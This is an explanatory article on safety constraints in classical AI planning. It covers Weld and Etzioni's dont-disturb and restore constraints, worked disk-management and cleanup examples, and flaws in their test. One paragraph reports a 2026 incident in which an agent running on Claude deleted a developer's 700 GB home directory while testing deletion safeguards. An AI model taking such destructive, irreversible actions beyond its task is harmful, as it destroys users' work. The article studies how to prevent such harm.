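# Safety as conditions to maintain or restore in AI planning

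## What does an AI planner do, and how can a correct plan still cause harm?

AI planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A planner is a program that takes a description of the world's current state, a description of the available actions, and a goal. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966 and the effort to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Researchers have since applied planners to freight logistics, a NASA deep-space mission, bridge and video games.

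People usually care about much more than the goal they give a planner. One way to protect the rest is to also give the planner conditions on the state of the world that its plans must respect. Weld and Etzioni (1994) made this idea precise in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*.

### States, actions and plans

In a task adapted from their paper, a software robot manages a disk that is more than 90% full. The disk holds paper.tex, which has no other copy; notes.tex, which is also on backup tape; and a compressed file of old mail. The goal is to bring disk use below 90%. The robot can delete a file, back it up to tape, compress it or uncompress it.

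A planner represents this world with fluents, which are statements that actions can make true or false, such as "paper.tex is on the disk" or "paper.tex is on tape". A state is a full description of the world at one moment. It can be written as a list of the true fluents, since any fluent not listed counts as false. Each of the three files has three fluents (on the disk, on tape, and compressed), and "disk use is below 90%" is the tenth, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable states. In the initial state, when the agent receives its goal, five fluents are true: all three files are on the disk, notes.tex is on tape, and the mail file is compressed.

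An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which come as a list of fluents to add and a list of fluents to delete. For the disk task the four actions look like this, with *f* standing for any of the files:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete *f* | *f* is on the disk | disk use is below 90%, if *f* is paper.tex or notes.tex | *f* is on the disk |
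| back up *f* | *f* is on the disk | *f* is on tape | nothing |
| compress *f* | *f* is on the disk | *f* is compressed | nothing |
| uncompress *f* | *f* is on the disk and compressed | nothing | *f* is compressed |

In this simplified example, deleting either .tex file frees enough space by itself. The mail file is too small to help, and compressing or uncompressing a file never moves disk use from one side of 90% to the other.

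The state after an action *a* follows from the state *s* before it by one rule:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes the deleted fluents from the state, then puts in the added ones. (Aiello and Georgievski add first and delete afterwards, which matters only if a fluent is in both lists.) The add and delete lists come from STRIPS, a problem solver for robots that Nilsson and Fikes designed at the Stanford Research Institute and described in *STRIPS* (1970). Their main concern was what an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system, built on general theorem proving, the programmer had to supply axioms stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and the program might then have to prove, after every move, that a given box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this by listing in each operator the relations it affects and carrying over all the others.

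This convention also matters for safety, because any damage the model covers appears in the listed effects of the action that causes it. Weld and Etzioni apply the convention strictly. A description of moving block A from B to C must include the fact that the top of B is now clear, because the planner will not infer it. If a harm is missing from the lists, the planner cannot detect it, and no constraint on its plans can rule it out.

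A planning problem consists of a set of fluents F, a set of actions A, an initial state I and a goal G, the set of fluents that must be true at the end. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ solves the problem if and only if each action's preconditions hold when the agent performs it and G ⊆ sₙ, where sₙ is the last state.

The two fixed lists cannot describe an action whose results depend on the circumstances. For example, moving a briefcase moves a document only if the document is inside. Planners describe such actions with conditional effects. *Hierarchical Finite State Controllers for Generalized Planning* (2019) gives the standard definition, in which an action has a set of conditional effects and performing it triggers exactly those whose conditions hold in the current state.

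All of this is classical planning, which makes strong assumptions. The agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state. Each action is indivisible and has one predictable outcome. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so no one else is working on the disk. Weld and Etzioni make all of these assumptions and list weakening them among their open problems.

Even under these assumptions, planning is hard. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Real tasks are also large. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the single action "load this container on this truck at this place" has 45 million instances.

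### Working backwards and detecting threats

A planner that starts from the initial state and tries every possible action will spend most of its time on loads that have nothing to do with the goal. Many planners therefore work backwards from the goal by regression, which computes what must hold before an action for some set of conditions C to hold after it:

regress(C, a) = (C \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a), provided that *a* deletes nothing in C

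Conditions that the action adds don't need to be true beforehand, because the action supplies them. The remaining conditions must be true before the action, along with its preconditions.

Suppose the user wants disk use below 90% and a copy of paper.tex on tape. Regressing these goals through "delete paper.tex" removes the first, keeps the second and adds the precondition "paper.tex is on the disk". The initial state satisfies the precondition but not the remaining goal, so the planner regresses again, through "back up paper.tex". This leaves only "paper.tex is on the disk", which is true at the start. The plan is to back up the file and then delete it. If the user had wanted paper.tex to stay on the disk, regression through "delete paper.tex" would have failed immediately, and the planner would have had to try deleting notes.tex.

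Weld and Etzioni build on a more flexible kind of planner, a partial-order planner, which adds steps to a plan without fixing their order until something forces the choice. *UCPOP* (Penberthy and Weld, 1992) describes one that can handle conditional effects. Whenever one step supplies a condition that another step needs, the planner records the dependence as a causal link. A threat is a third step that might come between the two and make the condition false. The planner can remove a threat by moving the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition or after the step that needs it. If the damaging effect is conditional, the planner can instead add a subgoal that keeps the effect from being triggered.

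In their example, a briefcase, a paycheck and a dictionary are all at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. UCPOP first adds the step of carrying the briefcase to the office, and uses the same step to get the dictionary there. The paycheck is already at home, so for that goal UCPOP only adds a causal link from the start of the plan to its end. The briefcase step threatens this link because moving the briefcase also moves its contents. UCPOP therefore adds a subgoal that the paycheck not be in the briefcase during the move, and meets it by adding a step that takes the paycheck out. The whole search took well under a second on an IBM workstation of the time.

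The paycheck stays at home, though, only because the goal includes it. Without that part of the goal, the same planner will produce a plan that carries the paycheck to the office. No causal link then depends on where the paycheck is, so moving the briefcase threatens nothing. Threat detection protects only the conditions on which the plan relies.

### Correct plans that do damage

Weld and Etzioni open with two scenarios. In one, a construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It repairs the road but then goes away, abandoning its steam roller on a highway full of traffic, along with spilled oil and lumps of tar. In the other, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to reduce disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but inspection reveals that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape.

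Neither agent malfunctions. In the disk task above, "delete paper.tex" is a complete one-step plan because its precondition holds and the resulting state contains the goal. "Delete notes.tex" is another. The first destroys somebody's only copy, while the second deletes a file that can be restored from tape, but both satisfy G ⊆ sₙ, and nothing else in the definition of a plan distinguishes them. Backing up paper.tex before deleting it is also a valid plan, but it has two steps, so a planner that prefers short plans will rank it below the destructive one. A faster planner would only find the destructive plan sooner. The model already contains the information needed to predict the loss, since the initial state shows that notes.tex is on tape and paper.tex is not, and the effects of deletion show which file will disappear.

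Harm from a correct plan differs from an accident caused by a mistake. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, reported that an agent running on Anthropic's AI model Claude had wiped out a developer's data folder, freeing 700 GB of disk space and destroying a week of work. The outcome resembles the kind of harm the 1994 paper describes. But the developer had asked for a script to clean up temporary files, and the agent deleted the folder by mistake while testing the script's safeguards. The agent failed at its task, whereas the softbot accomplished what it was asked to do, and checking its plan for errors would have found none.

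The two scenarios also involve different kinds of loss. Filling a pothole requires putting heavy equipment on the road for a while, so a rule against ever obstructing the highway would also forbid the repair. The harm came from the robot never clearing the equipment away. A deleted file with no copy can't be recovered, so the only protection is not to delete it. Weld and Etzioni therefore use two kinds of constraint: dont-disturb, for conditions that no step of a plan may violate, and restore, for conditions that must hold again when the plan ends.

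With only three files, the user could prevent the loss by adding "paper.tex is on the disk or on tape" to the goal. But the user would need a clause like that for every file worth keeping, and would have to repeat them all with each new request, whereas a standing constraint applies to every later goal. A classical goal also describes only the final state, so it can't require that something stay true along the way.

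### Why Weld and Etzioni chose a small language

They started from the First Law of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov put into a 1942 story. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and they took from it the idea that avoiding harm comes before obeying orders. They still had to represent harm so that a planner could reason about it in a practical amount of time, and three existing approaches offered ways to do this.

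The most widely used approach was a utility function, which ranks the states of the world from better to worse. A state without paper.tex would rank low, so the agent would avoid it. Weld and Etzioni accepted that a utility function can express more than their own constraints can, but they objected to the computation it requires. The agent has to find the best plan rather than any plan that reaches the goal, and in the worst case this means examining every plan. They preferred an agent that stops at the first plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraints.

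The argument is sound in practice but weaker in theory. Aiello and Georgievski note that deciding whether any plan exists and deciding whether one exists within a given length are both PSPACE-complete, so optimising is in the same worst-case complexity class, at least where "best" means "shortest". In practice, an agent that accepts any adequate plan can stop when it finds one, while an optimiser must also rule out better ones. Researchers still disagree about whether constraints or utilities are the right tool.

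General temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at which times, would have let the user define almost any notion of harm. The agent could then prove, before each action, that the action was harmless. Weld and Etzioni called this approach elegant but computationally intractable. They also considered planners that accept goals about stretches of time, including ZENO, which Penberthy and Weld had just built, but judged them too inefficient "at present". Unlike their other objections, this one depended on the software of 1994 and could go out of date.

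The remaining option was to do without planning. A reactive agent responds directly to its situation, with no lookahead, and a careful engineer might tune its responses so that it never does harm. But the engineer would have to do this separately for each goal the agent might pursue, and a general-purpose agent has a great many. People also disagree about what counts as harm. One user may want to keep a draft that another would delete, so the engineer would have to redo the work for every new user.

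Weld and Etzioni therefore limited what a user can say about harm to what a planner can check quickly. They compared this to older work on knowledge representation, where researchers had kept logical inference manageable by limiting the language in which a program stores its facts. Each constraint in their language is a logical sentence about fluents, placed under one of two headings, and the planner checks it with an extension of UCPOP's existing threat detection. They offered the language as an illustration of the technical problems that Asimov's law raises, without claiming that it was the "right" way to formalise the law, and closed with a long list of open questions.

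## How does a planner leave a protected condition undisturbed?

A dont-disturb constraint names a condition that no step of a plan may make false. Weld and Etzioni intended it for hazards that an agent should never cause, and their examples are deleting LaTeX files and handling a gun. To keep the softbot from destroying files that have no backup, they write:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

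The symbol ∨ means "or", and isa(*f*, file) means that *f*, which stands for any file, exists as a file on the disk. Replacing *f* with a particular file gives an instance of the condition, such as "paper.tex is on tape or on the disk". Under this constraint the agent may delete a file from the disk if it is also on tape, or erase the tape copy if the file is still on the disk, but it may not remove both.

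### The definition

The definition compares every later state with the initial state. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's *j*th action. Let C be the protected condition and θ a substitution of particular objects for the variables in C, so that Cθ is one instance of C. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

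Here ⊨ means the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left. If the plan leaves the order of some steps open, every order it allows must pass.

In the disk task, all three files are on the disk at the start, so all three instances hold in W₀. The one-step plan "delete paper.tex" fails because paper.tex is on neither the disk nor the tape in W₁. "Delete notes.tex" passes because notes.tex has a copy on tape. Backing up paper.tex and then deleting it also passes, since the file is on the disk or the tape after each step. The formula covers every state in the plan, so the agent can't make an instance false and then make it true again later. The separate restore constraint is for conditions where a temporary breach is acceptable.

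Weld and Etzioni also state the constraint in words, as a rule that none of the actions may make C false. This is stricter than the formula. Suppose the agent creates a scratch file, tmp.txt, uses it and deletes it. The deletion makes "tmp.txt is on tape or on the disk" false, which breaks the rule as worded. But that instance of C was already false in W₀, before tmp.txt existed, so the formula doesn't protect it. The formula gives the more sensible result here, because under the worded rule the agent could never delete its own files without first archiving them.

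But this leniency can also leave files the user wants unprotected. If a user asks the agent to download some results and then free disk space, the downloaded file is no more protected than tmp.txt unless the goal mentions it. The file becomes protected only with the next goal, which has a new initial state, and any scratch files the agent has left behind become protected then too.

### Violations that already exist

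The constraint doesn't require the agent to fix existing violations. Weld and Etzioni imagine a condition that no one else can read the files of a user called Gore. If others can already read Gore's .plan file when the agent receives its goal, the agent can leave it that way, but it must not make any more of Gore's files readable.

The formula also does not require the agent to preserve improvements it makes. The agent could close the .plan file and later reopen it, because that instance of the condition was false at the start. Likewise, an agent that begins with a gun in its hand may put it down and pick it up again. Anyone who wants the gun to stay on the table has to make that part of the goal.

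Weld and Etzioni accepted this to keep the constraints consistent. Earlier "behavioural constraints", such as those Drummond described in 1989, require a condition to be true over some stretch of time, and two of them can contradict each other. For example, if one rule requires all of Gore's files to be unreadable and another requires every .plan file to be readable, no agent can obey both once Gore has a .plan file. No program can always detect such contradictions, because the problem is undecidable for constraints in first-order logic.

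Dont-disturb removes the clash. If Gore's .plan file is readable at the start, the agent must keep it readable, and the rule about Gore's files does not apply to it. If the file is unreadable at the start, the reverse holds. More generally, Weld and Etzioni state that any set of dont-disturb constraints is mutually consistent. The empty plan changes nothing, so it satisfies every such set.

This is a weak kind of consistency. If a user protects every fluent, whether true or false, the constraints are consistent, but the agent can't change anything. The planner has to search to determine whether the constraints allow a particular goal to be reached.

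### A constraint that contradicts itself

Weld and Etzioni show how far the consistency goes with the constraint dont-disturb(P(*x*) ∧ ¬P(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They call it "perfectly legal" and say it forbids the agent from changing the truth value of any instance of P. If P(*x*) means "*x* is on the disk", the agent could not create or delete files.

As printed, however, their formula permits every plan, including one that wipes the disk. It protects an instance only if the instance is true in W₀. No state makes "paper.tex is on the disk and paper.tex is not on the disk" true, so the "if" half of the formula never applies.

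Reading the sentence one conjunct at a time fixes this. The single constraint becomes two, dont-disturb(P(*x*)) and dont-disturb(¬P(*x*)). A file that is on the disk at the start must then stay there, and a file that is absent must stay absent, as the paper describes.

The choice of reading also affects ordinary constraints such as "*f* is on the disk and *f* is on tape". As printed, the formula protects only files that have both copies at the start, and in the disk task only notes.tex does. Treating each conjunct separately also protects the disk copies of paper.tex and the mail file.

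But the repaired reading makes the meaning of a constraint depend on how the user writes it. The printed formula depends only on which states make C true, so two logically equivalent sentences always give the same constraint. It can't make P ∧ ¬P freeze P and Q ∧ ¬Q freeze Q, as the example requires, because both sentences are false in every state. Splitting a sentence into conjuncts removes this limit, but then (P ∨ Q) ∧ (P ∨ ¬Q) protects more than P, although the two are logically equivalent. If P is false and Q is true at the start, the split version forbids the agent from making Q false while P is false, whereas dont-disturb(P) allows it. A user can avoid the ambiguity by writing each conjunct as a separate constraint.

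### Testing each new action

Weld and Etzioni have the planner test every action before adding it, because generating complete plans and then checking each one against the definition would waste time extending plans that are already unsafe. The test uses a function, violation(E, C), which takes one effect E of the new action and one protected condition C and returns the circumstances in which E would make C false. If E makes P false and C is P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q, because C then becomes false only if Q is false too. It returns True if E is certain to make C false and False if E cannot make C false.

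When a protected condition is in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses joined by "and", it is easy to compute when an effect would break it. Each clause is a list of literals (fluents or negated fluents) joined by "or". An effect breaks a clause only if it contradicts one of the literals and all the others are false. For each clause with a contradicted literal, the planner therefore writes a formula saying that the other literals are all false, or True if there are no others. It then joins these formulas with "or".

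For the tape-or-disk constraint, which is a single clause, the function gives these results:

| Effect of the new action | Circumstances in which it breaks the constraint |
|---|---|
| paper.tex is no longer on the disk | paper.tex is not on tape |
| notes.tex is no longer on tape | notes.tex is not on the disk |
| paper.tex is on tape | False (no conflict) |
| disk use is below 90% | False (no conflict) |

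The function also gives the result that Weld and Etzioni wanted for P ∧ ¬P. An effect that makes an instance of P false contradicts the clause P, and an effect that makes it true contradicts the clause ¬P. Neither clause has another literal that could keep it true, so the function returns True in both cases and the planner detects every attempt to change P. The test therefore enforces the conjunct-by-conjunct reading, and it is the printed formula that needs correcting.

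### Four repairs

When the function returns False for every effect and every constraint, the planner adds the action as usual. Otherwise it has to make one of four repairs, which Weld and Etzioni call disavow, confront, evade and refuse.

**Disavow** means accepting the effect because it was already true in the initial state. Suppose the plan creates tmp.txt, and the planner considers a step that deletes it. The deletion makes "tmp.txt is not on the disk" true, and the function returns "tmp.txt is not on tape", which is true. But tmp.txt was not on the disk in the initial state either, so the planner adds the step.

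**Confront** applies when the damaging effect is conditional. The Unix command "mv paul mary" renames the file paul to mary and, if a file called mary already exists, destroys it. Luria's *Expressing Concern* (1987) uses this command to show how a correct answer can mislead. When a user asks how to move paul to mary, the UNIX Consultant, a help program from Berkeley, gives the command and warns that an existing mary will be lost.

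A planner can prevent the loss instead of warning about it, provided that *f* in the constraint stands for a file itself and not for its name. If *f* were a name, the planner would detect no violation, because a file called mary would still exist after the move. Let M be the file named mary at the start, and suppose that M has no copy on tape. The move then has a conditional effect: if M is named mary when the command runs, M ceases to exist. The planner can't disavow this effect, since M exists in the initial state, but it can add the subgoal that M not be named mary at that moment, and meet the subgoal by first renaming M to mary.old. If no file is named mary to begin with, the condition is already false and the plan needs no extra step.

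If an action has an effect of the form "when S, then E" and E would disturb a protected condition, the planner adds ¬S as a subgoal for the moment when the action runs. UCPOP used the same method for the paycheck in the briefcase, but a dont-disturb constraint makes the planner use it even for files that do not appear in the goal.

**Evade** uses the "or" in the constraint. When the planner considers "delete paper.tex", the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". Disavowing fails because the file is on the disk at the start, and confronting fails because deletion removes the file unconditionally. But the deletion is harmless if paper.tex is on tape afterwards. Regressing that requirement through the deletion gives the subgoal that paper.tex be on tape beforehand, which the planner meets with "back up paper.tex".

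The new subgoal rules out the destructive one-step plan and leaves the safe two-step plan. Deleting notes.tex still takes one step because its tape copy already satisfies the subgoal. A planner that prefers short plans will therefore choose to delete notes.tex, a deletion the user can reverse.

Confronting and evading both add subgoals, but for different moments. To confront an effect, the planner prevents it by making its trigger false before the action. To evade an effect, the planner lets it occur but ensures that something else keeps the constraint true after the action, which requires regression. For example, if an action deletes a file and erases its tape copy at the same time, a check before the action would find the tape copy and allow the action. Regression instead fails, because no earlier step can make the tape copy survive.

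The planner's last resort is to **refuse** the action and backtrack to look for another way to reach its subgoal. Suppose the backup command needs a tape with free space and there is none. The planner then can't get paper.tex onto tape, so it can't keep "delete paper.tex" in the plan. It can still delete notes.tex, which has a copy on an older tape. Rejecting a single action like this is a routine part of the search. Every route to the goal would be closed only if notes.tex had no copy either. In that case, Weld and Etzioni write, the agent should refuse the user's request.

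### A gap in disavow

Running the procedure by hand turns up a case where the rule for disavowing fails. The rule is that if the effect is true in the initial state, "then there is no problem".

Suppose thesis.tex is on tape but not on the disk. The user wants the tape blank and disk use below 90%, and disk use is currently just under that limit. The planner considers erasing thesis.tex from the tape. To evade the loss, it first copies the file to the disk, but the copy pushes disk use over the limit. The planner then looks for something to delete and considers thesis.tex itself. The order is copy, erase, delete, and the printed test accepts each step:

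| Step | Circumstances in which it breaks the constraint | Why the step passes |
|---|---|---|
| copy thesis.tex from tape to disk | False (no conflict) | there is nothing to repair |
| erase thesis.tex from the tape | thesis.tex is not on the disk | evade: the file is on the disk after this step |
| delete thesis.tex from the disk | thesis.tex is not on tape | disavow: the file was not on the disk at the start |

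When the plan finishes, the tape is blank, disk use is below 90%, and the thesis no longer exists. The instance "thesis.tex is on tape or on the disk" was true in W₀ and is false in W₃, so the plan violates the definition that the test was meant to enforce. Weld and Etzioni do not discuss this case.

The mistake is to treat the history of one fluent as the history of the whole condition. The rule is right when the condition is a single fluent, such as "*f* is on the disk", because if the file was not on the disk at the start, there was nothing to protect. But when the condition is "*f* is on the disk or on tape", a file that was not on the disk may have been on tape. The rule then fails if the plan moves the file from one place to the other and later removes it from the new place.

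Even paper.tex, the file in the paper's example, can be lost. The file starts only on disk. The planner backs it up to tape and then deletes it from disk, which is the approved way to evade. If a later step erases the tape copy, perhaps to free space, the effect is "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner can disavow that effect because it was true in the initial state, even though the erasure destroys the only remaining copy.

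The fix is to check whether the constraint's instance, rather than the effect, was true initially. If "thesis.tex is on tape or on the disk" held in W₀, the planner may not disavow. It must either evade, by ensuring that a tape copy exists after the deletion, or refuse. It may still delete the scratch file tmp.txt, which was in neither place at the start. For a condition with several conjuncts, the planner should check the clause that the effect threatens. Otherwise the problem with P ∧ ¬P would return, because the whole sentence is never true and the planner could disavow every change to P.

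The correction can use a check already in the same paper's procedure for restore constraints. Before posting a cleanup goal, that procedure checks whether the instance was true in the initial state.

### What the test costs

Weld and Etzioni report that each call to the violation function takes O(*ec*) time, where *e* is the number of literals in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint, written in conjunctive normal form. "Delete paper.tex" has two effects and the tape-or-disk constraint has two literals, so the planner makes about four comparisons. It makes them only when it adds a new action. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition S, refusing takes constant time, and evading takes as long as one regression.

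These figures assume that the constraint is already in conjunctive normal form, and converting it can make it exponentially longer. A condition of the form (P₁ ∧ Q₁) ∨ … ∨ (Pₙ ∧ Qₙ) has 2*n* literals but becomes 2ⁿ clauses, so twenty pairs produce more than a million clauses. Conditions like "on tape or on the disk" are far smaller.

The effect on overall search time is harder to predict. Search time grows roughly as *t* × *b*ᵈ, where *t* is the time spent on each partial plan, *b* is the number of options at each choice, and *d* is the number of choices on the way to a solution. The violation test adds a little to *t*. Refusing actions lowers *b*, which can make planning faster. Confronting and evading don't change *b* but add subgoals, which can raise *d*. Refusals can also raise *d*, because the constraint may rule out the easy plans. Weld and Etzioni note that in the worst case, the planner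 searches much deeper for a safe plan or never stops.

They add that safe planning remains a standard planning problem. In the disk task, for example, for every file that is on tape or on the disk at the start, "delete *f*" gets the extra precondition that *f* is on tape, and "erase *f* from tape" gets the extra precondition that *f* is on the disk. An ordinary planner will then produce only safe plans for these actions. The extra preconditions also avoid the gap in disavow, because they depend on whether the instance held at the start.

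The planner can also reject safe plans because it postpones decisions. UCPOP can add the step "delete ?x" before it has decided which file ?x is. Suppose the only constraint is that paper.tex must stay on the disk. The step violates this constraint only if ?x turns out to be paper.tex, but a test that treats the possible conflict as a real one will also rule out the harmless plan that deletes notes.tex. Weld and Etzioni concede in a footnote that their violation function may be too conservative when a variable is still open. They write that the plans it accepts are still safe, but the planner may lose completeness, the guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists. Penberthy and Weld had proved that the original UCPOP was complete. Weld and Etzioni believe that restoring completeness would make the violation function take exponential time in the worst case, though they give no proof.

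The 1994 paper reports no measured experiments. Penberthy and Weld had timed UCPOP on six small problems, which took between about half a second and two and a half seconds each, but Weld and Etzioni published no comparable figures for planning with dont-disturb constraints. They argue that the method is practical from an analysis of individual steps. That analysis is convincing for the test itself, but only experiments could show how often the constraints force a planner into a long search, and the answer would vary between domains.

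### Where the idea came from, and a later version

Weld and Etzioni credit earlier work on "goal conflict" by Robert Wilensky and, more extensively, by Marc Luria. When two of their goals conflicted, Wilensky's planners made resolving the conflict a further goal. Luria applied the idea to things that users want but don't mention.

Luria's planner, KIP, worked out the plans behind the UNIX Consultant's answers. Luria distinguished a user's general interests, such as preserving the contents of their files, from specific goals, such as preserving the contents of one particular file. KIP assumed that users had many such interests, and it inferred a specific goal only when a plan threatened an interest. An interest relates to a goal much as a dont-disturb constraint with a variable in it relates to the instance that a new action threatens.

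The two systems search for threats in opposite ways. Luria thought it hopelessly inefficient to compare every effect of a plan with everything the user might care about, and observed that human consultants consider only a few likely problems. A human expert therefore stored a list of "concerns" with KIP's plans, each with a number from one to ten for how likely and how serious the problem was. KIP ignored minor concerns, passed moderate ones on to the user as warnings, and changed the plan for serious ones. Weld and Etzioni's planner makes the exhaustive comparison that Luria wanted to avoid. This is practical because the user states only a few general conditions in advance and each comparison takes little computation. So the planner can't overlook a listed condition just because nobody expected a particular command to threaten it. But it only checks whether an effect breaks a constraint,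 so it has no equivalent of a moderate concern that it could pass on to the user as a warning.

A version of the constraint soon entered a shared planning language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined the Planning Domain Definition Language so that entrants in a planning competition could work from the same problem descriptions. Weld sat on the committee, and the manual drew on the one for UCPOP. PDDL includes an optional field for safety constraints, again illustrated by the requirement that every file be on the disk or on tape. The manual also repeats that the agent need not repair existing violations, using the same example of a readable .plan file.

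The wording fits that intention less well than the 1994 notation did. PDDL does not allow free variables, so the user has to write a single sentence beginning "for all files", which is false if even one file is in neither place at the start. A planner that compared only the whole sentence with the initial state would then protect no files. If the planner instead required the sentence to be true at the end, it would have to repair the old violation, which the manual says is unnecessary. To get the intended meaning, the planner must check the sentence separately for each file, just as it must check each conjunct of P ∧ ¬P separately.

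The larger change is in when a constraint must hold. Ghallab and colleagues describe safety constraints as goals to satisfy "throughout the planning process", but their rule requires only that a condition violated by a step be true again by the end of the plan. This makes little difference for a file with no other copy, because a lost file is still lost at the end. It matters much more for Gore's files, because under the 1998 rule an agent could open all of them to the public, carry out its task, and close them again before finishing. By then, anyone could have read them.

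## When can a planner disturb a condition and restore it afterwards?

Letting an agent break a condition and repair it before finishing is a bad rule for secret files, but it suits many ordinary conditions. A cook, for example, has to open drawers and dirty the counter. Weld and Etzioni introduced the restore constraint for such cases. Their examples of tidy behaviour are hanging up phones, closing drawers and putting utensils back in their place. For the softbot they write:

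restore(compressed(*f*))

The agent may then uncompress a file to use it, but it has to compress the file again before it finishes.

### The definition

The definition uses the same notation as the one for dont-disturb, with Wₙ for the state after the plan's last action and G for the goal. A plan satisfies restore(C) with respect to G if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The last part, G ⊨ ¬Cθ, means that the goal logically contradicts this instance of C.

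As with dont-disturb, the agent does not have to clean up after anyone else, but restore applies only to the final state. Any plan that satisfies dont-disturb(C) therefore also satisfies restore(C), because dont-disturb covers the final state too. The constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) protects only files that were compressed at the start, so an agent that compresses a file to save space may leave it compressed. A user who wants uncompressed files back as they were also needs restore(¬compressed(*f*)).

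The agent doesn't have to restore a condition that contradicts the goal, an exception that dont-disturb lacks. For example, if the user asks for the mail file in uncompressed form, the agent can leave it that way, because the goal contradicts "the mail file is compressed".

This exception is narrower than Weld and Etzioni's explanation of it. They say that an agent should obey a command even if it can do so only by leaving one file uncompressed. But the formula permits this only if the goal itself rules out compression. Suppose the user adds the constraint restore("*f* is on the disk") to the disk task. Every plan that brings disk use below 90% deletes paper.tex or notes.tex, and none of the four actions can put a deleted file back. The exception does not apply, because "disk use is below 90%" and "notes.tex is on the disk" could both be true on a larger disk, so they do not logically contradict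 each other. The conflict comes from the available actions, which the formula does not include, so no plan for this goal satisfies the constraint.

In practice the agent would still free the disk space, because the planning algorithm is less strict than the definition and drops any repair that proves impossible. The definition is hard to relax in the same way. It could excuse an instance whenever no plan can both reach the goal and keep that instance true, but this would not excuse the loss of either file, since the agent can keep either one by deleting the other. The definition would have to specify which combinations of losses are acceptable.

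### Achieving the goal, then cleaning up

Weld and Etzioni's algorithm has two phases. The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring tidiness. It then compares each effect of the plan's actions with each restore constraint, using the same violation function as for dont-disturb. If an effect could make an instance of a constraint false, and that instance was true in the initial state, the planner adds the instance as a clean-up goal that must hold when the plan ends. An effect that covers many objects, such as uncompressing every file in a folder, produces a clean-up goal for each file that was compressed at the start. The planner then extends its existing plan to meet these goals.

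For example, suppose the planner must print the mail file, which is compressed, and "print *f*" requires *f* to be on the disk and not compressed. In the first phase, the planner finds the plan "uncompress, print" and records a causal link between the two steps, because printing depends on the file being uncompressed. In the second phase, it finds that uncompressing the file has made "the mail file is compressed" false. That instance was true at the start, so it becomes a clean-up goal, and the planner adds a "compress" step to achieve it.

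The planner still has to decide where to put the "compress" step. Compressing the file between uncompressing and printing would break the causal link. Compressing it before the "uncompress" step would be useless, because "uncompress" would reverse the result. The order must therefore be uncompress, print, compress. Ordinary threat detection produces this order, so the planner needs no special rule that cleanup comes last.

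A clean-up step can disturb another condition. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore applies the same test to every step it adds in the second phase. Because "wipe the counter" threatens "the floor is clean", the planner posts another clean-up goal. It can meet that goal by sweeping the floor afterwards, or it can confront the effect by catching the crumbs as they fall.

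The choice would matter if sweeping raised dust that settled on the counter. Wiping would then dirty the floor and sweeping would dirty the counter, so whichever came last would leave a mess. The planner would have to catch the crumbs. If it kept adding wiping and sweeping steps instead, it would never finish.

When the planner runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and goes on to the next. It handles clean-up goals that contradict the user's request in the same way. The algorithm as described does not check for such contradictions before posting a clean-up goal, although doing so would avoid a search that is bound to fail. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that an unachievable clean-up goal could keep the planner running forever, so a working agent would need a time limit for each one.

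### When the first phase makes the wrong choice

Because the planner ignores tidiness in the first phase, it can commit to a mess it could have avoided. Weld and Etzioni give an abstract example in which two actions both achieve the goal safely, but only one causes irreparable damage.

For example, suppose the goal is a glass of water on the table, and a restore constraint covers "the bottle is sealed". The agent can open a sealed bottle or use the tap. Both take the same number of steps, and the planner happens to choose the bottle. In the second phase it posts the clean-up goal "the bottle is sealed", finds no action that reseals a bottle, and gives up. The final plan breaks the seal, even though using the tap would have satisfied the constraint.

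The planner could revise its original plan whenever a clean-up goal fails. Weld and Etzioni point out that this might lead it to search through every way of achieving the user's goal, and they had rejected utility functions to avoid that kind of search. The planner could instead include the protected conditions in its goal from the start. If it had to end with a glass of water and a sealed bottle, it would fill the glass from the tap. But then a single condition that the agent could not restore would make the whole problem unsolvable. The planner would also have a goal for every compressed file on the disk, including thousands that its plan would never touch.

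Some losses are also necessary to complete a task. Weld and Etzioni observe that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the question is how many to break. They suggest a further type of constraint that would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but note that the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

### Why cleaning up is usually cheap

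Weld and Etzioni report that none of these difficulties arose in the cases they studied. Their softbot had no trouble searching old mail files for a message and then compressing the files again. They give two reasons to expect this in software and in kitchens.

Most actions in places such as kitchens and computer systems are reversible. Uncompressing a file has an exact inverse, and a few actions will clean up most messes in a kitchen. This is partly because people have arranged things that way. Weld and Etzioni credit the idea to Hammond, Converse and Grass, whose 1992 work on "the stabilization of environments" also briefly mentions "clean up plans", a precursor of the restore constraint. Installing a dishwasher stabilises a kitchen in this sense, and giving a command an inverse does the same for a computer system. Both changes make the agent's task easier without improving the planner.

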